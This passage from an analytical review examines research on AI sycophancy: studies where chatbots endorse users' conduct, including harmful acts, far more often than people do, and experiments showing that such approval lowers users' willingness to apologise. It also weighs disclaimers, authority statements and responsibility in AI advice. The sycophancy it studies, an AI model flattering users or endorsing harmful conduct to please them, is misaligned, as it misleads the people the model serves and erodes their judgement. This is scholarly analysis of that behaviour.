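| Action endorsement rate | 39% | 91% | 91% | 89% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 have the same rate, although GPT-5 approved twice as often. Together, the models approved about twice as often as people and disapproved about a sixth as often. Their low disapproval accounts for more of the gap than their high approval. If the models had approved only as often as people but still disapproved as rarely as they did, their rate would have been 79%. It would have been 57% if they had disapproved as often as people and kept their own level of approval.

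The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, but that figure is a difference in percentage points. The models' affirmation rates average 87%, about 48 points above the human rate of 39%, so the models were more than twice as likely as people to approve when they gave a verdict.

The human figure depends on who answered. For all but 39 of the questions, the human reply came from Reddit and was usually the one with the most votes. Professional columnists answered the other 39. Strangers on a public forum may criticise more freely than a friend would, so a chatbot might seem less unusual if compared with the people users would otherwise have asked.

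### Quarrels and harmful acts

The second set of questions was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the top comment blamed the poster, so the human approval rate was 0% by construction. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases when told to give only a verdict, and in 56% when they could answer freely.

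A model that answered at random would also clear about half of these posters, so the 51% does not by itself show that the models favour whoever is asking. To show that, we would also need to know how often they clear posters whom the forum cleared, and whether they switch sides when the other person tells the story. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* makes a similar comparison for factual questions. It tests each question with and without a user's wrong belief attached, so any extra errors must come from the belief. Cheng and colleagues instead compared the models with people, so their figures do not separate agreement caused by the user from any general leniency in the models.

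For the third set, the researchers took 6,560 sentences from an advice forum, each describing a potentially harmful act, such as deception, self-harm or breaking the law. The average endorsement rate was 47%, again counting only explicit verdicts. Across all replies, the models approved of the act about 10% of the time (author's calculation). Endorsement rates among explicit verdicts ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3, with 25% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 29% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5's rate was 57%, but it gave an explicit verdict in only 8% of its replies.

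Some of the sentences, such as "She begged me to tell her who it was, and so I did," are hard to judge without the rest of the post. Two research assistants checked a sample. One judged that 85% of the sentences described something a model should not affirm, and the other judged that 97% did.

The other models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B and Mistral Small 24B. The researchers tested all 11 between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for the models people use now. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models in 2026, but they measured which arguments a model raised, not whether it approved of the user's conduct.

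Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o through the API, the connection that software developers use, and chose a version from before the update that drew public complaints about flattery. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the API and some through the ordinary chat interface. The extent to which the models encouraged delusional and conspiratorial thinking differed greatly between the API and the chat interface. Rates of approval might also differ.

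### Three experiments on being told you were right

To find out what approval does to people, Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two, participants imagined that they were the poster in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. In one, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, while they are at the home of his brother, whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The forum had blamed all four posters, but GPT-4o's replies had supported them. Some participants read the supportive reply, which told the man that he had been thoughtful and should not feel guilty. Others read a reply with the opposite verdict, which GPT-4o wrote using the arguments in the forum's top comment. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and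 how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Depending on the group, hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table gives the differences the researchers report. The average ratings are approximate because the author calculated them from those differences and percentages.

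| | Vignettes, warm or neutral style | Vignettes, AI or human label | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Sense of being right after criticism | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Sense of being right after approval | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Difference | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Difference in willingness to repair | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The differences in points are a better guide than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same difference in the live chat would have been 33% instead of 25%.

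Approval also changed what people wrote. Half of the messages from participants who had read approving replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three-quarters of the messages from those who had read criticism. This may be partly because the approving replies rarely raised the other person's view. In the live chat, fewer than 10% of the approving model's turns included a prompt to consider it, a much smaller share than for the critical model. The two groups therefore received different arguments as well as different verdicts, and the experiments can't show which mattered more.

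### Approval or criticism?

Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice or one that received a neutral analysis, and participants rated themselves only once, at the end. The difference between the groups could therefore come from approval, criticism or both. For example, if people in the live chat would have rated themselves at 5.2 without advice, then approval would have had no effect and criticism would have lowered ratings by a point.

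Judging by the averages, much of the effect may have come from criticism. After approval, participants' sense of being right was almost the same in all three experiments, at 5.1 to 5.3. After criticism it ranged from 3.3 to 4.2, which accounts for nearly all of the variation in the size of the effect. The rating after criticism was highest in the live chat, perhaps because people defend their own conduct harder than an imaginary person's. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differ in many other ways, and approval may still have raised ratings above what they would have been without any advice.

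It is also unclear which group in the live chat ended up further from the truth. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable arguments could support either person, and no forum had judged them. One chatbot approved of everybody and the other condemned everybody, so neither verdict was evidence about the user's conduct. The experiment shows that people follow such verdicts, but not that only the approving one misled them. There is more reason to think that approval misled people in the vignettes, because the forum had blamed the posters.

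*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, includes the comparison that is missing here. In their first experiment, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, talked to GPT-4o, and rated both again. According to Hedrih, one group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to validate their views, another to one that challenged them, and a third to GPT-4o without special instructions. The control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

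*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. If both figures use the same baseline, validation accounts for 54% of the gap between the two chatbots (author's calculation). If the split were similarly even in the live chat, approval would have raised people's sense of being right by about half a point on the seven-point scale. A quarrel with a friend differs greatly from a debate about gun control, but the result makes it less likely that criticism alone produced the difference in the live chat.

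The validating chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 percentage points. These changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation. The researchers had expected GPT-4o without instructions to make attitudes more extreme too, but Iyer reports no significant increase.

This matters because Cheng and colleagues present their approving chatbot as a fair stand-in for ordinary ones. They gave the live-chat conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the hidden instructions, and both models endorsed the user's actions about as often as the approving version had. Both findings could be right if ordinary models are quick to approve of a user's conduct but more careful about politics. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose experiment did include people who decided alone, found that even a deliberately sycophantic chatbot did not push users further towards the choice they were leaning to.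 However, their chatbot still gave users arguments for the other side, which the approving chatbot in the live chat rarely did.

Rathje and colleagues attributed the more extreme political attitudes mainly to one-sided facts, not to validation. If the same is true of personal conflicts, hearing only one person's side may do more harm than hearing "you're not in the wrong." But personal conflicts may work differently, since people can look up facts about gun control but often ask about a quarrel to be told who was right.

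### Whether people prefer approval

Cheng and colleagues report that participants in all three experiments rated the chatbot's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality when it took their side. In the first vignette experiment and the live chat, they also trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. The researchers worry about a feedback loop, because companies train models partly on users' ratings and users rate approving replies higher.

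The study compared the approving chatbot with one that found fault with its users, so we can't tell from it whether people would prefer approval to a balanced reply. In the live chat, the critical version condemned people over ambiguous conflicts about which it had far less information than they did, so trusting it less may be reasonable. The "dependence" in the paper's title is also based on what people said, after one session, that they would do. The researchers did not observe whether anyone returned.

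Rathje and colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence, because their participants chose chatbots that validated their views over ones that challenged them. Talking to a validating chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This suggests one reason for the preference, though here too the alternative was a chatbot that disagreed.

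### Friendly wording and a human name on the advice

The first vignette experiment varied the style of the replies as well as the verdict. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", but kept its content. The preprint's regression results can be used to estimate the effect of approval separately for each style (author's calculation, in points on the rating scales).

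| Effect of approval compared with criticism | Machine-like style | Friendly style |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of being right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |

The chatbot's style made no detectable difference to how people judged their own conduct. This null result is fairly informative for the sense of being right, because the effect itself is about 2 points and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between styles runs only from −0.51 to 0.38. The result for willingness to repair is less precise, and a friendly style could have made that effect up to 50% larger without the experiment detecting it.

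The lower rows show that when the replies sounded friendly, people no longer trusted the approving one more than the critical one, and they were only slightly keener to return to it. The researchers make little of this. It seems to have happened because a friendly tone made criticism more acceptable. Among people who read criticism, it raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.41 points. Only the integrity result remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, and only barely, so the finding needs replicating. If it holds, a company could make a chatbot more critical without losing many users, as long as its tone is friendly.

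A friendly style may still cause harm in another way. The vignette experiment changed only the wording and kept the verdict the same, but training a model to be warmer can also change its verdicts. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that such models can become more likely to agree with their users' mistakes.

In the second vignette experiment, all participants read replies in the machine-like style, but the researchers told half of them that another person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more on every measure, with the largest difference in integrity, at 1.09 points. They also thought the reply was better and were more willing to return for advice. But the label made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

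This is another gap between trust and reliance, similar to the symptom-checker result, where listeners preferred the human-like voice but did not follow its advice more. Telling users that advice comes from an AI may therefore make them more sceptical of the adviser without making them less likely to accept its approval.

### Advisers who seem objective

Participants in the label experiment also rated how objective the adviser seemed. The more objective they found it, the larger the effect of approval. With each unit of perceived objectivity, the gap between the approval and criticism groups widened by 0.72 points for the sense of being right and by 0.52 points for willingness to repair.

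Cheng and colleagues describe this as perceived objectivity amplifying sycophancy. It fits the idea of perceived endorsement well, because approval from someone with no reason to flatter ought to count for more. But the gap could also widen because people take criticism more seriously when they think an adviser is objective, which would lower ratings in the group it criticized. The result may simply show that people follow an adviser more closely when they think it is impartial, whether it approves or criticizes.

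The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to see the adviser as objective, and a participant who already found a reply convincing could well have called it objective for that reason. To test the effect directly, the researchers could have told some participants that the adviser had read both people's accounts and others that it had read only one.

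A general liking for AI had a similar but less reliable effect. In the first vignette experiment, approval made people with positive attitudes towards AI feel even more in the right, but the live chat experiment did not confirm this.

The experiments do show that users do not readily recognise bias in their favour. In the preprint, 7% of the written comments on the approving version and 8% of those on the critical version called it objective, fair or unbiased, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither version was, since one had instructions to side with the user and the other to condemn her. The percentages are low, but participants were giving general impressions and had not been asked about bias. When Rathje and colleagues measured perceived bias directly, people did see it in the chatbot that disagreed with them.

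### Replies meant to be neutral

In the limitations of the Science paper, Cheng and colleagues say their experiments had no neutral group because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is the paper's most relevant observation about perceived endorsement, but it gets only one sentence, and the article itself gives no figure for how often this happened.

The same difficulty appeared in their audit, where two research assistants sorted a sample of replies. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an explicit verdict was approving or disapproving, but only 49% of the time when they had to use all four categories. Most of the disagreements were over whether a reply was neutral or implicitly approving. If trained readers often disagree about this, ordinary users probably will too, and a user who hopes for approval has a reason to find it.

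This could affect a large share of conversations. About 72% of the models' replies to requests for advice contained no explicit verdict, and the action endorsement rate excludes these replies. If users often read approval into them, they feel approved of in far more than the 25% of replies that explicitly approve. The same may be true of advice from people, since 68% of the human replies had no explicit verdict either.

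Although a neutral reply is hard to write, the researchers could have included a group that received no reply. Comparing that group with people who read the supposedly neutral analysis would have shown how much the analysis raised readers' sense of being right. The researchers could also have asked those readers whether they thought the AI approved.

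## Telling users that the decision is theirs

A developer who wants to stop users from reading approval into a neutral analysis could add a sentence to it. This could be a disclaimer about the limits of the advice ("this may contain errors"), an authority statement about who makes the decision ("the final decision is yours"), or a scope statement about what the analysis covers ("these are only the arguments in favour").

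### The job-offer reply with each sentence added

The chatbot gave the woman with the two job offers five points in favour of the smaller company. If it had added that its reply might contain errors, she might have looked up the salary and timed the commute. If all five points were true, she would have found no mistakes, and checking could have made her surer of her choice.

If the chatbot had added that the final decision was hers, she would have learned nothing from that, since nobody else could accept the job for her. The statement would be true whether the chatbot had compared both companies fairly or given her a one-sided list.

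Only a scope statement, such as "these are only the arguments in favour of the smaller company", would have shown her that the chatbot had left out the drawbacks and had not considered the other company. She could then have asked about both.

In the earlier calculation, the list takes her from 50% to 98% sure that the job is a good choice if she assumes that the chatbot picked its five facts at random. An authority statement would leave her at 98%. A disclaimer might make her cautious enough to discard one of the facts, but four favourable facts picked at random are still 14 times as likely for a good job as for a poor one, so she would be 93% sure. With a scope statement, she should stay at 50%, because she would know that the facts were not picked at random.

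Scope statements have limits too. A user who reads one still has to ask for the missing facts, and a developer can't print the same statement under every reply, because it would be false when the reply is a balanced comparison. Users may also give the statement too little weight, as participants seem to have done with the caveats in Leung and Urminsky's experiments. However, those caveats only mentioned a few facts from the other side and did not say that the answer was one-sided.

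*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) comes closest to testing a scope statement. Some participants saw an overview of the AI's values before writing with its help, and the paper reports that this reduced their reliance on it. However, the overview described the AI's general leanings, not what a particular text had left out.

### Whether disclaimers create overconfidence

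*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) claims in its full title that AI disclaimers create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions. In its experiment, 52 people read short passages of general guidance on finance, medicine or AI. They gave 378 sets of ratings, scoring from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each passage, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

The experiment varied where the disclaimer appeared but used only one wording for each topic. The finance and medical passages carried a note that they were general information and not professional advice. Only the passages on AI carried a warning that they might be "inaccurate or incomplete". The effect of the wording therefore can't be separated from the effect of the topic.

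Participants found the passages credible, with average ratings of 3.94 for trust and 4.04 for correctness. They trusted the medical passages most, at 4.15, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI. The position of the disclaimer made little difference to its reported influence.

| Position of the disclaimer | Sets of ratings | Reported influence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 99 | 3.12 |
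| Small text at the end | 99 | 3.23 |
| Bold text at the end | 86 | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 94 | 3.26 |

In the first row, participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence just above the middle of the scale. Most of the reported influence must therefore have come from something other than the disclaimers, such as a habit of choosing middling answers. Showing a disclaimer raised the rating by 0.11 to 0.28 points, and the differences were not statistically significant.

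Todkar also suggests that people have learned to ignore banners, because the top banner scored 3.11 on the AI passages, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. With 153 ratings of AI passages spread over four positions, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.3 (author's calculation), so a gap of 0.01 is no evidence either way.

Disclaimers create overconfidence only if they make people trust the same passages more and that extra trust is mistaken. Todkar collected the ratings needed to test the first condition but doesn't report average trust with and without a disclaimer. The study can't test the second, because it didn't score the accuracy of the passages. They avoided specific advice and may well have deserved a trust rating of nearly 4.

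The evidence for the title's claim comes from participants' written comments. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Some users may well react this way, but a few comments can't show how disclaimers affect users on average.

A larger experiment gives some evidence against the claim. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and asked them to estimate how many beans were in two jars. Participants answered each question before and after seeing good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and earned a bonus for correct answers. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw a disclaimer urging them to verify it. A third group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth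 saw advice that implied an answer without stating it.

The disclaimer was the only one of the three changes that helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and it did so only on the LSAT questions, not on the jars. On the LSAT questions, it also reduced overconfidence among people who relied on the advice, bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. In general, the changes made people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice.

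People who were warned relied less on the advice, but mostly did not get better at telling good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, treats this as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That summary is slightly misleading, because relying less on advice is a change in behaviour.

None of this shows whether a disclaimer protects people from false confirmation. Bo and colleagues measured reliance only when the participant's first answer conflicted with the advice, which left out cases where GPT-4o repeated the participant's mistake. The situation of the woman with the job offers is similar, because nothing in the reply gives her a reason to reconsider.

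### Deciding with only one option

A person can officially be the decision-maker and still have no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe.

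Everyone had the same role, but participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the others. They also felt they had contributed less to the outcome and understood the situation less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions.

Participants given only one action could still reject it, so they formally had a choice. They rarely rejected it, because no other action could save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and conclude that people feel responsible only when they have a meaningful choice.

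The experiment can't fully establish this, because the number of options also affected how well people did. The AI always left the correct action available, so participants with only one action made better decisions in the first nine rounds than the other three groups, which performed about equally well. Participants rated their responsibility only once, at the end, and those who had crashed several drones through their own mistakes had more to feel responsible for. The ratings would follow the same pattern if participants were partly judging those earlier mistakes.

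In the last round, every action crashed the drone, whether participants had one action or six, so that all of them would experience at least one crash. If the ratings did reflect that final crash, people felt more responsible because they saw more buttons, even though the extra buttons gave them no more control over the result.

It is also unclear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, the number of options did not change how responsible they judged the AI to be, but the results section reports a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six. Their judgements of the developer's responsibility did not change.

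Faas and colleagues explain that moral responsibility usually requires a person to have contributed to the outcome and to have understood the situation well enough. The woman with the job offers meets the first condition because she can accept either job. Telling her "The final decision is yours" reminds her of that but doesn't help her meet the second condition. A list of one company's advantages gives her little of the information she needs to choose.

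Advice can also affect how much control people feel they have, even when the decision is formally still theirs. *The Transparency Paradox* reports an experiment in which 557 business students made organisational decisions with an AI's recommendations. Those who received detailed reasons rated their autonomy slightly lower than those who received little explanation (3.73 versus 3.84). *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026), on AI in care settings, similarly notes that suggestion systems that sound too prescriptive or confident can seem to take responsibility away from the people offering support. Telling users that the decision is theirs may do little to counteract this if the rest of the reply sounds like an instruction.

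### Responsibility is different from reliance

Responsibility concerns who should answer for a decision, so a user can rely on every word of an analysis and still regard the decision as entirely hers. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes interviews with people who had received an AI's reasoning about moral decisions. They treated the AI as a guide to the correct answer but did not feel that they had given up control. One said, "I felt that the authorship was mine." Telling them that the decision was theirs would have repeated what they already believed.

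Other participants saw an AI's decisions without the reasoning and described the AI as having little authority. If this is typical, the reasons matter more than any formal authority the AI seems to have. Telling users that the decision is theirs does not change those reasons.

People judging someone else's decision also treat responsibility and punishment separately. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that observers held a human adviser more than twice as responsible for selfish behaviour when the decision-maker had followed the selfish advice as when she had defied it. When she had followed the advice, they held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one. But they punished the decision-maker no less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

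A person who delegates a decision relies completely on the other party. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 people could make a charitable decision themselves or delegate it. The choice was between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Depending on the group, the delegate was an AI or another participant.

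In the first experiment, 17% of participants delegated to the AI and 7% to the human. In the second, which used larger samples from Germany and the United States, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to the human. Participants in the second experiment also rated how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and how much moral obligation they felt, and their answers were averaged on a five-point scale.

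| Available delegate | Responsibility of people who decided themselves | Responsibility of people who delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.97 | 3.21 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |

Hüholt concludes that delegation lowers perceived responsibility, and does so more when the delegate is an AI. But participants chose whether to delegate, and people who don't want responsibility are probably more likely to delegate. The perceived-responsibility scale makes this problem worse because one of its three questions asks how much responsibility participants wanted.

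Participants were randomly offered either an AI or a human delegate, so comparing everyone offered an AI with everyone offered a human is a fairer test. Combining the figures in the table with the delegation rates gives an average responsibility score of 3.85 for the AI group and 3.83 for the human group (author's calculation). If delegating lowered responsibility by the amounts in the table, the AI group should have scored about 0.14 lower than the human group, because more of its members delegated and each lost more responsibility. People may have felt more responsible for keeping a decision they could have given to an AI, which would have cancelled out the loss. But the experiment does not show that offering an AI delegate made people feel less responsible overall.

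The reasons people gave in the first experiment also suggest that handing over responsibility was not the main attraction of the AI. Hüholt's percentages of those who delegated correspond to 13 people who wanted to hand responsibility to the AI and 12 who wanted to hand it to the human. By contrast, 30 people chose the AI because they thought it would make a better decision, and only one chose the human for that reason. People may not admit to avoiding responsibility, and Hüholt argues that they talk themselves into believing in the AI's ability. In the second experiment, people who could delegate to an AI did rate its ability higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical, but only by 0.18 points.

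An experiment with 200 people links responsibility to reliance more directly. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave participants an AI's recommendations in a task about prices, with or without explanations of how particular features had affected each recommendation. The explanations directly reduced how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. But they also led people to trust the AI's competence more and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and people who did so gave up correct answers more often.

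If feeling less responsible makes people careless, a sentence that returns responsibility to users might make them more careful. This is probably the best argument for authority statements. However, Matschak and colleagues varied the explanations, not how responsible participants felt. People who had followed the AI into a mistake might have blamed it afterwards, which would produce the same link. The researchers also counted a case as "no consultation" if the AI's advice didn't change the participant's answer, so their analysis again left out false confirmations.

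### Calling the AI an assistant

An AI's job title can indirectly indicate who has authority. "Assistant" suggests that the user is in charge, while "manager" or "analyst" suggests that the AI has more status. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) compared such titles in three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read a short description of an AI, sometimes with a picture of its interface, and rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to use it. A separate group had rated how critical each task was, meaning how personal it was and how much harm a failure could do.

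| Task | How critical the task seemed | Willingness to use an "assistant" | Willingness to use the higher title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday work problems (task manager) | 4.54 | 5.14 | 5.46 |
| Tutoring (teacher) | 4.98 | 5.22 | 5.54 |
| Improving a credit score (credit analyst) | 5.44 | 5.02 | 4.63 |

People preferred the higher title for the first two tasks and the assistant for the third. Yanit suggests that people facing a critical task feel vulnerable, look for a helper and resist an AI that seems to outrank them.

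Each difference is small and only just statistically significant, but the reversal is less likely to be due to chance. The effects of the title in the first and third experiments are about three standard errors apart (author's calculation). The cause of the reversal is less clear, because Yanit never varied how critical a task was within an experiment, so the task, the titles and the participants all changed between experiments. Participants' average age, for example, was 29 in the first experiment and 37 in the third. An "analyst" may also sound less friendly than a "teacher", whatever the task.

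The experiments measured willingness to use an AI, not reliance on its advice, since participants received none. They give little support to the idea that "assistant" makes people feel in charge. After adjusting for how human-like the AI seemed, Yanit found no significant effect of its title on how much control people expected to have over it in any of the three experiments.

Descriptions of an AI's role can change what people believe about it, but *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that they had mixed effects on reliance. How much control users keep also depends on how they use the AI, so *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* distinguishes between consulting an AI, letting it draft a message and letting it act.

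### Why an authority statement could help or backfire

No published experiment appears to have varied what an AI says about who decides, while keeping its analysis the same, and asked users whether they thought the AI approved. One may exist in a neighbouring field, since researchers on persuasion between people have studied phrases such as "you are free to choose". *Polite But Boring?* (2026) comes fairly close. It compared three ways of phrasing chatbot feedback to people whose plans conflicted with recommended behaviour, such as choosing a salty meal against dietary advice, but it did not vary who had the final say.

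An authority statement may well make people more careful. A user who reads that the decision is hers may remember that she will live with the consequences, and may look for what the chatbot has missed. Matschak and colleagues found a link between responsibility and mistaken reliance, which would fit this explanation.

Telling users that the decision is theirs may not work for the people who most need to hear it. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 people to sort facts about food from myths and let them choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers. People who tended to leave decisions to others looked at the answers more often but spent less time reading the explanations. The study shows only a correlation, but users with this habit might also skip a statement that the decision is theirs. Some users ask a chatbot, unprompted, to decide for them, and they may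 take the statement as a polite refusal.

Users may also read the statement as permission. A friend who lists five advantages of a job and ends with "but it's your decision" seems to have no serious objection, since she would presumably have mentioned one. The woman could read the chatbot's sentence the same way and feel freer to accept the job. After five drawbacks, the same words would sound more like a warning, so their effect probably depends on what comes before them.

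The permission could also make it easier for her to dismiss disagreement. If the chatbot's analysis favours her choice, she can count it as approval, and if it favours the other company, she can remind herself that the decision is hers and ignore it. Either way, she keeps her first choice. An authority statement could therefore reduce automation bias while making confirmation bias worse.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a European savings bank. Customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a human banker had the final say over the AI's recommendations than when the advice came from an AI alone. That was sensible if they thought the banker had checked the advice. When a user has the final say over her own decision, no one checks the advice unless she does.

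### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment on authority statements could adapt the design of *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). In that study, participants decided whether to approve a budget and rated their confidence in an expert's evaluation, both before and after talking to an assistant. The assistant argued that the budget was too high but did not recommend a decision. The new experiment could replace the conversation with a fixed written analysis, so that every participant read the same arguments.

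Each participant would first choose between two options and rate their confidence. They would then receive a list of arguments for one of the options, chosen at random, with no verdict. Depending on the group, the list would end with nothing, a disclaimer, an authority statement or a scope statement. A fifth group would receive no list, to show how much confidence changes when people simply answer twice. Everyone could then open the arguments for the other option before making a final choice and rating their confidence again.

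Participants would say whether the AI had favoured their first choice, favoured the other option or taken no position. "No position" would be the correct answer for everyone who had read a list, so the share who thought the AI had favoured their first choice would measure perceived endorsement. The question has to come after the final decision, because asking it earlier might prompt participants to think about what the analysis had left out.

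| Outcome, compared with the same list and no added sentence | If the authority statement prompts scrutiny | If users read it as permission |
|---|---|---|
| Share who think the AI favours their choice, after a list that supports it | Lower | Higher |
| Share who open the arguments for the other option | Higher | Lower |
| Confidence after a list that supports their choice | Lower | Higher |
| Share who keep their choice after a list that supports the other option | Depends on what they find | Higher |

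If all four outcomes stayed about the same, users were probably ignoring the sentence. Each group would need about 390 people who had read a list supporting their choice to give the researchers a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who think the AI favours that choice (author's calculation). Finding no difference in a smaller experiment would be weak evidence that the sentence has no effect.

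Half of the choices should have a known correct answer, so that researchers can count false confirmations and check whether any fall in confidence was justified. The other half should be personal choices with no known correct answer, such as which of two jobs to take, because people may be more likely to read approval into an analysis when they care about the answer.

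## Which advisers people choose and which ones move them

People rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side. An adviser can do this by recommending their preferred decision for different reasons, or by starting from their reasons and recommending a different decision.

Suppose the woman with the job offers prefers the smaller company because she wants wider duties. If a chatbot recommends that company for its short commute, and she doesn't mind commuting, its agreement gives her choice no support. If it argues that the larger company would give her wider duties, she should take the objection seriously, because it is based on what she wants and she can't dismiss it as a difference in taste.

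### Three advisers built from one person's values

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of adviser people would rather ask. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. The researchers treated the option that matched a participant's higher-scoring value as the participant's favoured decision.

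In one dilemma, someone has to choose between attending her friend Maya's 30th birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. A language model wrote four replies to each dilemma, one for each combination of decision and value, and participants saw three of them. The table shows the replies for a participant who scored loyalty to friends above achievement. The last column covers all eight dilemmas.

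| What the adviser shares with the participant | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya is anxious and needs her friend there | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Keeping commitments under pressure builds a reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | An exhausted guest can't give Maya real attention | 40% |
| Neither | Stay at home | The presentation is a test of competence | Not offered |

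When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own, they picked the reasons-only adviser significantly more often than either of the others. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative to the decision they favour if it rests on values they hold.

### Whether participants wanted to hear an objection

However, participants never said what they would do. A person who values her friends above achievement may still stay home to prepare. For her, the reasons-only adviser is the only one of the three that recommends what she was already going to do.

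Suppose participants ignored the reasons and picked an adviser who recommended what they would do themselves. If the questionnaire predicted their decision correctly 60% of the time, the two advisers who recommended the favoured decision would split that 60% evenly, and the reasons-only adviser would get the other 40%. The real figures are almost identical, so people who only wanted agreement could have produced this result.

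The author picked the 60% figure to produce the match, so the match doesn't show that participants chose this way. But when two advisers recommended the same decision, their reasons made no detectable difference (31% and 29%). Participants may not have noticed the reasons much. In a pretest, readers could usually tell which value a single reply appealed to, but when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5.

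The choice of dilemmas may also matter. In the questionnaire, 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success, so in the four dilemmas where these conflicted, the reasons-only adviser usually recommended the self-interested option and gave a considerate reason for it. It told people to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could press for better conduct from inside. It told a pianist to charge her friend for playing at a fundraiser because honesty about money prevents resentment.

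Participants preferred the reasons-only adviser more strongly in these four dilemmas than in the others. Some may have liked this adviser because it justified what they were tempted to do, which would be closer to confirmation bias than to open-mindedness.

Participants' explanations are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. The most common reason, mentioned in 31 of the 95 explanations analysed, was that the preferred adviser matched the participant's thinking, values or choices. People gave this reason about as often for the adviser who matched only their reasons (10 times) as for the one who matched only their decision (12) or both (9). To find out whether people want an objection, researchers could ask participants for their decision before showing them the replies, and include the missing fourth adviser.

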